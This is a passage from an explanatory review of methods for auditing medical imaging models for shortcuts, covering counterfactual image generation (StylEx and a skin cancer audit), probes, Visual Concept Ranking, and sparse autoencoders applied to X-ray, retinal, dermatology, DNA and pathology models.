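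The comparison also distinguishes using information from merely containing it. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the suspect model's internal features with an AUC of 0.924, and almost as well from the balanced network's (0.909), even though the balanced network had much less reason to rely on sex. A developer who tested only whether the features contained that information would have had the same concern about both models.

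OSCAR was less successful at locating the shortcut in chest X-rays than in photographs of faces. In the photographs, it identified the lower part of the face as the source of a gender shortcut in predicting hair colour. Turning down the regions it identified raised one network's accuracy in the worst-affected group from 21% to 75%. In the X-rays, the regions it identified were scattered, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image. Turning them down raised accuracy in the worst-affected group only from 26% to 30% for one network and slightly lowered it for the other.

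OSCAR needs images that line up with one another. Its users must also name the suspected attribute and have it recorded for every patient, so OSCAR won't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. Its maps come from Grad-CAM or a similar method and have the same faults, although averaging over many images removes some of the noise. Achara and colleagues propose it as a routine audit, in which developers respond to a high correlation by retraining the model with more counterexamples and measuring again.

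## Altering images until the model changes its mind

A counterfactual image is a copy of a real image that software has altered just enough to change the model's prediction. If a model calls a mole malignant, and the copy it calls benign shows the same mole in a lighter brown, the model probably relies on pigment. Counterfactual images can show which property of a structure, such as its size or brightness, matters to the model. Unlike OSCAR, they can also expose a shortcut that nobody suspected.

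Software can easily change a model's prediction by following the gradient and adjusting every pixel slightly, but the changes often look like faint speckle that means nothing to a doctor. Researchers therefore use a generative model, a network that produces realistic images, and allow only changes that this network can produce.

### Training a generator around a frozen classifier

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied a method called StylEx to medical images at Google. They started with a trained classifier *C* and froze its weights. They then trained three more networks together. An encoder *E* turns an image *X* into a vector, a generator *G* turns the vector back into an image, and a discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. The encoder and generator learn to minimise a loss with three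 parts:

L = L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls

L_rec = |X − G(E(X))| + LPIPS(X, G(E(X)))

L_cls = KL(C(X), C(G(E(X))))

L_adv is high when the discriminator recognises the copy as a fake, which pushes the generator towards realistic images. L_rec, the reconstruction loss, measures how much the copy differs from the original, both pixel by pixel and by LPIPS, which approximates how different two images look to people. L_cls, the classifier loss, measures how far the classifier's prediction for the copy is from its prediction for the original.

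Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of an eye a 90% chance of low haemoglobin, partly because of a thin line of eyeliner. A copy without the line looks almost the same, so the reconstruction loss is small. But if the classifier gives the copy only 60%, the classifier loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Drawing the eyeliner brings this loss back towards zero, so the generator learns to reproduce small details that affect the classifier's output.

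The next step is to identify those details. The generator contains a list of 5,952 numbers, many of which control a single visible property, such as the width of a blood vessel. Lang and colleagues discarded 2,048 of them because they produced coarse and often unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations on 1,000 images and recorded how often the prediction moved by more than 0.15. They kept a number, which they call an attribute, if the prediction moved that much in roughly 10% of the images in both classes or 20% in one, and if raising and lowering the number had opposite effects. This left between three and nine attributes for each classifier. The generator can redraw a patient's image with only one of these attributes raised or lowered.

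### Cataracts, eyelids and eyeliner

Lang and colleagues tested the method on three types of image and eight prediction tasks. Some tasks served as positive controls, because doctors already know what a correct explanation should look like.

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Changes that raise the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.87 | Spokes in the lens; dimmer red reflex |
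| Front of the eye | HbA1c of 9% or more | 0.70 | Paler eyelid margin; thinner corneal arcus |
| Front of the eye | Haemoglobin below 11 g/dL | 0.79 | Fainter vessels in the conjunctiva; thicker eyeliner |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.71 | Wider veins |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure | 0.78 | Narrower arteries |
| Retina | Male sex | 0.94 | More visible vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina |
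| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.97 | Larger left ventricle; wider mediastinum; different exposure |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.96 | More conspicuous bones; lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs |

In the controls, the method found signs that doctors already recognize. Any ophthalmologist can see cataract spokes, and doctors already associate wide retinal veins with smoking and narrow arteries with high blood pressure. These results make the method more credible for the stranger attributes, but the classifiers for HbA1c and smoking fall well short of the AUC of about 0.8 that Lang and colleagues had set as the standard for a model worth explaining.

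HbA1c is a blood measure of average sugar levels over recent months. The classifier gave higher scores when the generator made the edge of the eyelid paler, which no clinician had identified as a sign of poorly controlled diabetes. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists suggested a possible explanation: disease of the meibomian (oil) glands in the eyelid, which is more common in people with diabetes. They also listed medications, irritants and cosmetics as possible confounders. The study did not show that patients with pale eyelids had diseased glands, so the gland explanation is still a hypothesis.

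The association with corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea, was puzzling. Both the ring and high HbA1c become more common with age, yet a thicker ring lowered the model's HbA1c prediction. Explaining this took people who knew the source of the photographs, a screening programme for diabetic eye disease in Los Angeles. The programme referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of HbA1c and eye disease by age supported this explanation.

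The eyeliner finding was easier to explain. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. When the researchers gave the same classifier a second output for sex, that eyeliner also raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. On average, women wear more eye makeup than men and have lower haemoglobin, so the eyeliner is a proxy for sex. The panel noted that the result might differ among people with darker skin or lighter eyeliner.

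In a Google Research post with the same title as the paper, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) list the four categories into which the panel sorted its findings:

- a known association
- an association already in the clinical literature that may deserve more statistical work
- a new association that deserves investigation
- an association that probably reflects confounding or another bias

The categories are expert judgements about images, and the panel discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes that passed the automatic filter. A specialist had chosen those 15 partly because the change was easy to see and physiologically plausible, which favours attributes that medicine can already explain. The panel attributes the effect of exposure to portable X-rays of sicker patients, but this explanation is hard to rely on because the paper links abnormality to overexposed films in its results and to underexposed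 ones in its abstract.

### Race in chest X-rays

The tasks included race because of an earlier finding that nobody could explain. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists cannot do. One network design identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 in three collections of chest X-rays. The AUC stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on the other collections. A network also reached 0.92 on neck X-rays. Banerjee and colleagues treat race as a social and political category, so the networks must have used something that correlates with it, whether in patients' bodies, their medical care or the way technicians took the images.

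The obvious explanations accounted for little of the model's ability to predict race from medical images. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the researchers capped image brightness at 60% to hide differences in bone density, but the model's AUC was still 0.96 in one dataset and 0.94 in another. The journal version, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, reports AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body mass index.

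Banerjee and colleagues then filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, so the image looks blurred. A high-pass filter removes the broad shapes and leaves edges and grain. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blurring was obvious. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even after the anatomy had disappeared and radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

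The researchers also couldn't trace the models' ability to recognize race to one part of the X-ray. They divided each image into nine squares and trained networks to distinguish White patients from the others. Removing any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and networks given only a single square from the top row still reached 0.87 or 0.88. Covering the areas that Grad-CAM highlighted left an AUC above 0.86. The information is evidently spread across the image and available in several forms, so a test that removes one source tends to leave the others intact.

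StylEx gave the first specific leads, including the position of the collarbones, which sat lower relative to the lungs when the generator raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Collarbone position depends on how the technician takes the X-ray. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand, which makes the collarbones appear lower, and from front to back through patients in a hospital bed, which makes them appear higher.

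The panel had expected the opposite result, because Black patients in the United States are hospitalised more often and should have more bedside films. But in this dataset, from a Boston hospital's critical care units, bedside films made up 69% of Black patients' images and 76% of White patients'. The collarbone finding may therefore have reflected the type of film.

Film type alone can explain little of the classifier's performance. By the same counts, standing films made up 31% of Black patients' images and 25% of everyone else's. A model given only the film type would have an AUC of about 0.53, compared with 0.96 for the actual classifier. Collarbone position could carry other information, such as posture, but most of the classifier's success must come from elsewhere. The more conspicuous bones may contribute, although the test with capped brightness suggests that a network can succeed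 without them.

Later studies looked more closely at how technicians acquire and process the images. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could predict race from the number of pixels in each shade of grey. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that it could, even though these counts contain no information about body shape. The 2026 paper also cites work that found view position and other technical settings to be major contributors. Grey levels depend on exposure and image processing as well as tissue, so pixel counts alone can't separate technical causes from physical ones.

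Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease from frontal X-rays, then froze them and tested how well a new output layer could predict race from their internal features. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race was 0.623. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs reduced it to 0.593 and barely affected the AUC for diagnosis, which fell from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them reduced the AUC for race to 0.566, but diagnosis fell to 0.696. Neither method made a clear difference on images from the original hospital. In a similar test, Banerjee and colleagues had found an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The figures aren't directly comparable, but Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal images, one per patient, and took other precautions against bias, which may explain part of the gap.

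A different type of audit describes the images in words. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a race classifier on 15,000 X-rays and collected the images it labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. Their system used language and vision models to propose differences between small samples of the two groups, then scored each proposal on all the images. For the images labelled White, it listed catheters and breathing tubes in particular positions. For those labelled Asian, seven of the top ten differences were normal findings, such as well-expanded lungs.

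Shen and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the classifier's success comes largely from non-biological confounders. They compared two sets of images without altering any, so they don't know whether removing a catheter would change the prediction. Their system also ranked the correct difference first in only 47% of cases on its own benchmark, and it would have difficulty describing fine grain that radiologists can't see. Technical settings clearly contribute to the prediction of race, but no study here explains the networks' success on high-pass images.

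### Sex in the retina

Networks can also tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, a task ophthalmologists don't train for. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.93 for both left and right eyes, close to the 0.94 that Lang and colleagues found.

StylEx linked more visible choroidal vessels to male sex, although earlier research on the choroid had suggested the reverse. The panel suspected that the men and women in the dataset differed in short-sightedness or retinal pigment. Pigment could hide the vessels behind it, and Lang and colleagues also report that more pigment raised the predicted chance of female sex. This is a hypothesis about one attribute, and the panel didn't evaluate in detail the five others that passed the filter for this task.

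### An audit of five skin cancer classifiers

The StylEx panel discussed a few attributes at length. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) had dermatologists look through thousands of counterfactual images, so the team could also count how often each kind of change occurred. They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes: two from academic research (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two from smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and one they built themselves in the style of a competition winner (SIIM-ISIC).

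For each photograph, a generator made one version that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. Comparing these versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original, because generators can leave their own marks, such as a slight blur, on everything they produce. Such marks should appear in both versions and so mostly cancel out. DeGrave and colleagues also modified the generator's training to discourage alterations that don't affect the classifier.

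Two dermatologists independently compared each pair of images without knowing which version was which. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described any differences in their own words. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and usually pushed the prediction towards melanoma, as it would a dermatologist's. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks or the number of colours in a lesion.

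But the classifiers also relied on the surrounding skin. Hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint all affected predictions, sometimes in opposite directions for different classifiers. In ordinary photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference overall between the benign and malignant versions of an image, and the malignant version consistently had the darker skin. This difference was most prominent for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, whose training images showed only light skin.

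DeGrave and colleagues could check the effect of the pink tint independently, because ordinary software can shift an image's colours without a generator. They made 20,260 images pinker, all taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. The change shifted DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had indicated. This is the strongest evidence in the audit, since it doesn't depend on the generator or on what the dermatologists noticed. The researchers could not repeat the check for most other attributes, because no available tool could reliably make a change such as adding a pigment network without altering something else.

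The audit also measured how often each classifier agreed with the dermatologists about which version of an image looked more malignant. Scanoma agreed with them most often, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. Among these five classifiers, agreement with dermatologists was therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

### Diffusion models and edits that change the patient

Many newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image through a series of small corrections. To edit a scan, software can add some noise to it, then remove the noise while steering the result towards a new description. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) adapts large general-purpose image models to edit chest X-rays.

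The cues an edit can reveal depend on what guides it. If a researcher types "with pneumonia", the generator draws whatever it has learned to associate with those words, and the researcher checks whether the classifier responds. *RoentMod* used edits of this kind. They are a good test of a specific suspicion, but a classifier that relies on a hospital stamp might not respond to the added pneumonia, and the edited image would not reveal the stamp. Finding unsuspected cues requires letting the classifier guide the edit, as StylEx does. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also approaches counterfactual images from the classifier's perspective.

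An edit can also change features that identify the patient. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) points out that most text-guided methods aren't directly trained to preserve identity. This has caused little concern on chest X-rays, where the skeleton and the outline of the heart differ so much between people that they are hard to lose. In retinal OCT, which uses light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section, identity depends on subtle features, such as the thickness of those layers, that even a small edit may alter. The paper therefore uses separate classifiers to check whether the edited scan still appears to come from a person of the same sex and from the same eye. If an edit that adds disease also changes the apparent sex, the diagnostic model's score could shift because of either change.

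### Changes the generator can't separate or draw

The same problem affected the dermatology audit. When a generator darkens the background skin, the new image could show a person with darker skin or a photograph taken in poorer light, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which the classifier responded to. Either would be worrying, since cameras often reproduce dark skin badly. StylEx reduces the problem by changing one attribute at a time, but an attribute is only a number inside the generator. If most people in the training photographs who wear eyeliner also wear mascara, one number may control both.

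A generator that can't reproduce the fine grain of an X-ray can't show that a classifier relies on it, and may instead draw attention to a weaker cue that it can reproduce, such as the collarbones. A partial check is to run the classifier on both the original image and the generator's unaltered copy. If the scores differ greatly, the generator has lost something the classifier uses. StylEx also needs fairly standardised images, and Lang and colleagues expect it to work poorly on ordinary skin photographs, where backgrounds and camera angles vary widely.

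People then have to recognise what changed. Lang and colleagues found some attributes that experts could see changing but could not describe or explain. In the dermatology audit, an attribute's frequency depended partly on how easily the dermatologists noticed it, so a subtle change with a large effect on the prediction could rank low.

Even a perfect counterfactual image is evidence only about the classifier. Drawing eyeliner on a photograph raises the predicted chance of low haemoglobin, but eyeliner doesn't cause anaemia. The pale eyelids are harder to interpret because disease could plausibly cause them. The generator would produce the same image whether the pallor came from damaged glands, a medication or a habit of wearing makeup, so telling these causes apart requires examining patients' eyelids.

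## Reading named concepts from the model's internal activations

A counterfactual image can reveal only cues that the generator can draw. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between receiving the image and making a prediction. One pathology model turns each small patch of tissue into 1,280 activations, none of them labeled. Researchers use probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders to connect such numbers to things people can name, such as plasma cells or pen marks.

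### Present or used

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's activations. The researcher freezes the model, records its activations *a* for many patients, and fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

p(concept) = σ(w · a + b)

The product w · a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and σ converts that sum to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe works on new patients, the activations contain information about the concept. Sutariya and Petersen used this kind of probe to test for race in chest X-rays.

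As the OSCAR experiments suggested, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Suppose a model has two activations, a₁, which measures haze in the lungs, and a₂, which identifies the hospital. If its pneumonia score is 3a₁, a probe can read the hospital perfectly from a₂, but changing a₂ wouldn't change the score. If the score were 3a₁ + 2a₂ instead, the model would depend on the hospital, and the probe would give the same result.

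The obvious way to measure use is ablation, which means setting part of the network to zero and running the model again, but this can also be inconclusive. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined one attention head, one of the units that compute a transformer's attention. In 62% of clinical X-rays, this head placed 34.6% of its attention on annotations. Painting over the annotations reduced that attention in 158 of 200 images. But switching off the head shifted a diagnostic classifier's confidence by only about 0.01 on average, with no significant difference between X-rays that triggered the head and normal ones. The classifier may ignore the annotations, or other heads may carry the same information, so that removing one head changes little.

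Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared probes with ablation (removing an internal feature) in language models. The probe read only the activations at the last position in the text. In 213 of the 548 cases where ablation had a non-negligible effect, the removed feature was never active at that position.

### Visual Concept Ranking, step by step

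A concept vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers can find it with a probe, but the probe doesn't measure how the model's output would respond if the activations moved slightly in that direction. They can measure this by calculating the directional derivative. In the example with the score 3a₁, the derivative is 3 in the haze direction and 0 in the hospital direction.

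Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, built an audit on this idea for models that answer written questions about images. Their list of candidate concepts includes the 20,000 most common English words as well as dermatology terms, so nobody has to guess the shortcut beforehand. The method has four steps:

1. **Label the images automatically.** A separate model, CLIP, represents images and text in a shared space, as Merlin does. The label Y(i, k) is the cosine similarity between the vector for image *i* and the vector for word *k*, and it estimates how strongly the image shows the concept.

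2. **Fit a regression for each concept.** The researchers show the audited model every image with the same question and record its activations at the end of the prompt. They stack these into a table *A*, with one row per image, and find the weights that best predict the labels *y*ₖ:

   wₖ = argmin ‖Aw − yₖ‖² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, the problem would have no unique solution, because there are thousands of activations and only hundreds of images. Rescaling *w*ₖ to a length of 1 gives the concept vector *v*ₖ.

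3. **Calculate the directional derivative.** The task score *S* is the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "malignant", adjusted for the length of the answer. The sensitivity to concept *k* is the average over all N images:

   ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ

   A positive value means that moving the activations towards the concept makes "malignant" more likely.

4. **Test for significance.** The researchers draw new sets of images at random from the original set, repeat the procedure on each, and use a t-test to check whether the average ψₖ differs from zero. With K concepts, they require p < 0.05/K, which is 0.0000025 for 20,000 words.

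The last step is less strict than it appears, because resampling the same images more times lowers the p-value without adding any patients. The procedure is fast, though, taking at most about 90 seconds on one graphics card to rank 20,000 concepts for one layer of a model.

### Squares, circles and a reversed correlation

Janizek and colleagues first tested the method on generated pictures of simple shapes, where they could measure the right answer. They trained models on pictures in which a feature, such as being a square, was correlated with the label "positive" to varying degrees. They then compared ψ with the change in the model's output when the feature was present. Across 800 data points, the correlation was 0.53. It exceeded 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but the method failed on the two pairs that concerned position (left or right, and top or bottom). Heatmaps are good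 at showing position, so the two tools complement each other.

A harder test simulated a hospital auditing a model without access to its training data. In training, one feature always accompanied the label "positive", while a second appeared in only 10% of positive pictures and 90% of negative ones. The second feature should therefore lower the model's score. The researchers reversed this pattern in the audit pictures, where the second feature appeared in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives.

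Visual Concept Ranking correctly identified the second feature's direction as negative in 92% of 60 conditions. A correlational method, which checks only whether a concept and the model's output rise together across the audit pictures, did so in 18%. In a hospital where most pneumonia X-rays carry a stamp, the correlational method would report that the model relies on the stamp even if the stamp had no effect on the model's output.

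Two details make the 92% a little less impressive. The first feature predicted the label perfectly, so a model could have ignored the second, but the benchmark counted a negative sign as correct in every condition. The researchers also had to adjust some of the words, because "empty" and "filled" were not significant for hollow and solid shapes, while "loops" and "spots" were. That was easy to notice with shapes the team had drawn itself, but it would be much harder with an unfamiliar sign of disease.

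### Ink on the skin

The dermatology experiments followed up on earlier research into how GPT-4o classifies skin lesions. That research found that the model did about equally well on light and dark skin, but that adding worked examples to the prompt improved its performance on dark skin and worsened it on light skin. Janizek and colleagues couldn't read the activations of a commercial model, so they looked for an open one that behaved the same way and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct.

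In this model, the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) raised the predicted chance of malignancy in every setting except light skin with worked examples. The images that activated these concepts most strongly showed blue and purple ink rather than tattoos or bleeding. Dermatologists often use such ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so it is an artefact of care already given, like the chest tube in a collapsed lung.

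To test this, the team generated pictures of bare skin and drew four purple dots on each. On dark skin, the dots raised the predicted chance of malignancy whether or not the model was given worked examples. On light skin, they raised it only when the model had no worked examples. This matches the pattern expected from the concept scores, and the test doesn't depend on CLIP or on any concept vector. It confirms that ink affects the predictions, but it can't show whether ink also accounts for the change in accuracy.

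In a larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, the concepts "neck", "collar", "teeth" and "hair" lowered the predicted chance of malignancy. The matching images showed faces, necks and scalps. The model also gave generated pictures of faces and scalps a lower chance of malignancy than generated pictures of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues warn that this bias could lead to missed cancers on those parts of the body. That is plausible, but the plain skin pictures had no lesions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would miss a melanoma on a scalp.

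They also asked the model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which was most active on films with pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

Words like "wiring" and "tattoo" come from CLIP, so they are only rough captions, and someone has to look at the images to find out what a concept vector represents. Janizek and colleagues describe their method as a way of generating hypotheses, and the ink finding is convincing because of the manual edits.

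### Splitting activations into features

Visual Concept Ranking can test only the concepts on its list. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into recurring components first, and people name them afterwards.

The splitting is necessary because a single activation usually mixes several concepts. In *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, Le, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied PLUTO, a model that represents each patch of tissue with 384 activations. One of these was higher for large cells, for purple backgrounds and for cells that weren't elongated. Mixing concepts lets a network represent more of them than it has activations, as long as few of the concepts occur together. For example, two activations can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart.

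A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the original activations *z*, turns them into a longer list of features *h*, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those features:

h = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ)

ẑ = W_d h + b_d

loss = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second adds up the features, which penalises having many active at once. Some newer versions drop this penalty and keep only the *k* largest features for each image. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what those images have in common.

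Le and colleagues turned PLUTO's 384 numbers into 3,072 features. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.7 with the number of plasma cells (a type of immune cell) in the patch, and almost none with other cell types. The highest correlation for any of the original 384 numbers was 0.29. Concepts are less mixed in at least one CT model. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that ten of that model's existing activations were enough to detect a typical chest finding about as well as the full list, with a mean AUC of 0.798.

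A model can contain a named feature without using it for a given prediction. To test whether a prediction depends on the feature, researchers apply attribution to features instead of pixels, or set the feature to zero and run the model again.

### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

The best-known attempt to use this method to make a medical discovery involves Pleiades, a model of human DNA built by the company Prima Mente. In January 2026, Prima Mente and Goodfire, a company that specialises in model internals, reported that they had traced the model's detection of Alzheimer's disease to an unexpected signal. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* gives the details.

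Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Some of this DNA carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Earlier research had linked changes in these tags to Alzheimer's disease. Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter of DNA or a methyl group. Prima Mente trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of the disease. The patients and controls were well matched by age and sex. The classifier combines the vectors of individual fragments into one vector for each region of the genome, then combines those into one vector for the patient.

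Goodfire first trained probes that recovered both a fragment's methylation and its length from Pleiades' last layer. Using a sparse autoencoder and gradient-based attribution, it then found that nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation.

The length of a DNA fragment could plausibly carry biological information. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools, with about 147 letters on each spool, or 167 including the connecting stretch. Where the DNA breaks depends on how the cell packed it and how the cell died. Researchers already use fragment lengths to detect cancer early, but nobody had applied them systematically to Alzheimer's disease.

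Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. The team calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It kept the 11 selected in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data and put them into a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum. It did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. The table shows how each classifier performed on 25 people from a separate cohort.

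| Information used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably performs better than chance, since its interval excludes 0.5. But with only 25 people, the intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so the claim that length works better is still tentative. The outside test was worthwhile even at this size, because picking 11 measures out of 2,478 with data from 81 people could easily produce a good result by luck. The outside cohort differed in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis.

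Goodfire also ran its final classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease and got an AUC of 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). The company takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's disease and not common to all diseases that destroy brain cells. But a classifier that failed on the new dataset for technical reasons would also score about 0.5.

Goodfire says that fragment length may track the disease or may only correlate with confounders. One possible confounder is blood handling. If a sample waits too long before processing, white blood cells break open and add long strands of DNA, so a difference in waiting time between patients and controls would show up as a difference in fragment length. Ruling that out requires larger cohorts, and showing that the disease produces the short fragments requires laboratory work. The sparse autoencoder gave researchers a reason to look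 at fragment length first, among thousands of possible signals.

### Labels written by another model

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, far more than specialists have time to inspect, so many teams use a second AI model to name them.

In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports. They showed MedGemma, another medical model, the X-rays that most activated each feature and asked it for a description. They then gave MedGemma the description and a mixture of X-rays, half of which activated the feature, and asked which ones matched. MedGemma exceeded 70% accuracy for 21 distinct descriptions of the autoencoder's features, compared with two for MedCLIP's original activations.

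Several of those descriptions combine a disease with the equipment used to treat it. One mentions a severe collapsed lung together with lines and tubes, and another a cardiac device with fluid in the lungs. An auditor would need to know which of the two activates the feature, and can't learn this from the label. If MedGemma has learned to associate tubes with collapsed lungs, it could name a tube feature after the disease, and the name could then pass MedGemma's own check. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the names.

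The largest such study in radiology had a low success rate. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) examined MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o described nearly all of the 16,384 features, and a language model then used each description to predict when the feature would be active. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, and 46% scored below 0.5. The best-described features included ones for the placement or removal of chest tubes and for the word "however" in a report.

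The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they didn't trust it to interpret X-rays. This seriously limits the method for finding hidden associations, because a feature that responds to something in the image that no radiologist has ever written down will get a vague or wrong label, and may end up among the 46%.

Bouzid and colleagues also tried to control MAIRA-2's reports by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, a technique called steering. If a feature represents fluid around the lungs, strengthening it should add that finding without changing the rest of the report. But even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way, and across features the unintended changes outnumbered the intended ones. In one case, strengthening a feature labelled as notifying someone by telephone added a finding of a collapsed lung. The label may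 have been wrong, or the feature may have mixed several concepts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations that 909,873 CT and MRI images produced in two trained models and, as a control, in one with random weights. Some of the autoencoders reconstructed the random model's activations well, even though those activations were of little use for recognising anatomy (an AUC of at most 0.651, against 0.907 for the trained version of the same model). Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are meaningful.

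With only ten features, the trained model kept 87.8% of its AUC. Guessing would score 55% on the same scale, so the ten features kept about 73% of the model's performance above chance. MedGemma again wrote the descriptions and judged them, in separate runs. It picked the right description out of five for 70 of 100 features in one model and 83 of 100 in the other, though these were the 100 most coherent features in each. The study shows that sparse autoencoders can find organs and scan types, but not whether they can find signs of disease, because the images contained no diseased cases.

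### Hospitals, stains and folded tissue

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain to make the cells stand out. Colours vary with the laboratory's chemicals, and the images' sharpness and contrast vary with the scanner. Developers train large "foundation" models on these images without labels, then build many diagnostic classifiers on the vectors the models produce. Any trace of the hospital in the vectors passes to every classifier built on them.

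The traces of the hospital are strong. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten public models and calculated a robustness index for each, which is above 1 if biological features outweigh the signature of the hospital. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises the probe results from that study, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the models.

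The same study also showed that this hospital information affected predictions, which its presence alone would not establish. It traced the mistakes of cancer classifiers built on these models to images of other cancer types from the same hospital. The classifiers were confusing different diseases because the slides came from the same place. A later comparison of 20 models, also described in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found none fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the vectors for each hospital did not remove the drop in performance between hospitals.

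Average scores can hide failures on individual images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) scored images one by one and found that, for every tissue-patch model it tested, the confounders outweighed the biology in some images, even when the typical image was fine.

Sparse autoencoders can reveal some of these traces. In PLUTO, Le and colleagues found features for marker ink, leftover brown stain, blur and damage from cutting the tissue. Nearly half of the features (47.2%) responded to only one family of stains, which isn't necessarily a fault, because different stains show different structures. Features in the early layers mostly followed colour, while those in later layers were linked less to colour and more to cell types. This suggests that the model discards some stain information as it processes the image.

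If a feature encodes an artefact, a developer can set it to zero before it reaches the classifier. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tried this with the model Virchow2 in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026). Their sparse autoencoder turns 1,280 activations into 40,960 features, of which only 30 are active for each patch. They deliberately trained a tumour classifier on data where folded tissue appeared with normal samples, then tested it on data where the folds appeared with tumours. The share of tumours it detected fell from 99% to 61%. Switching off five features for tissue folds raised the share to 95% without retraining.

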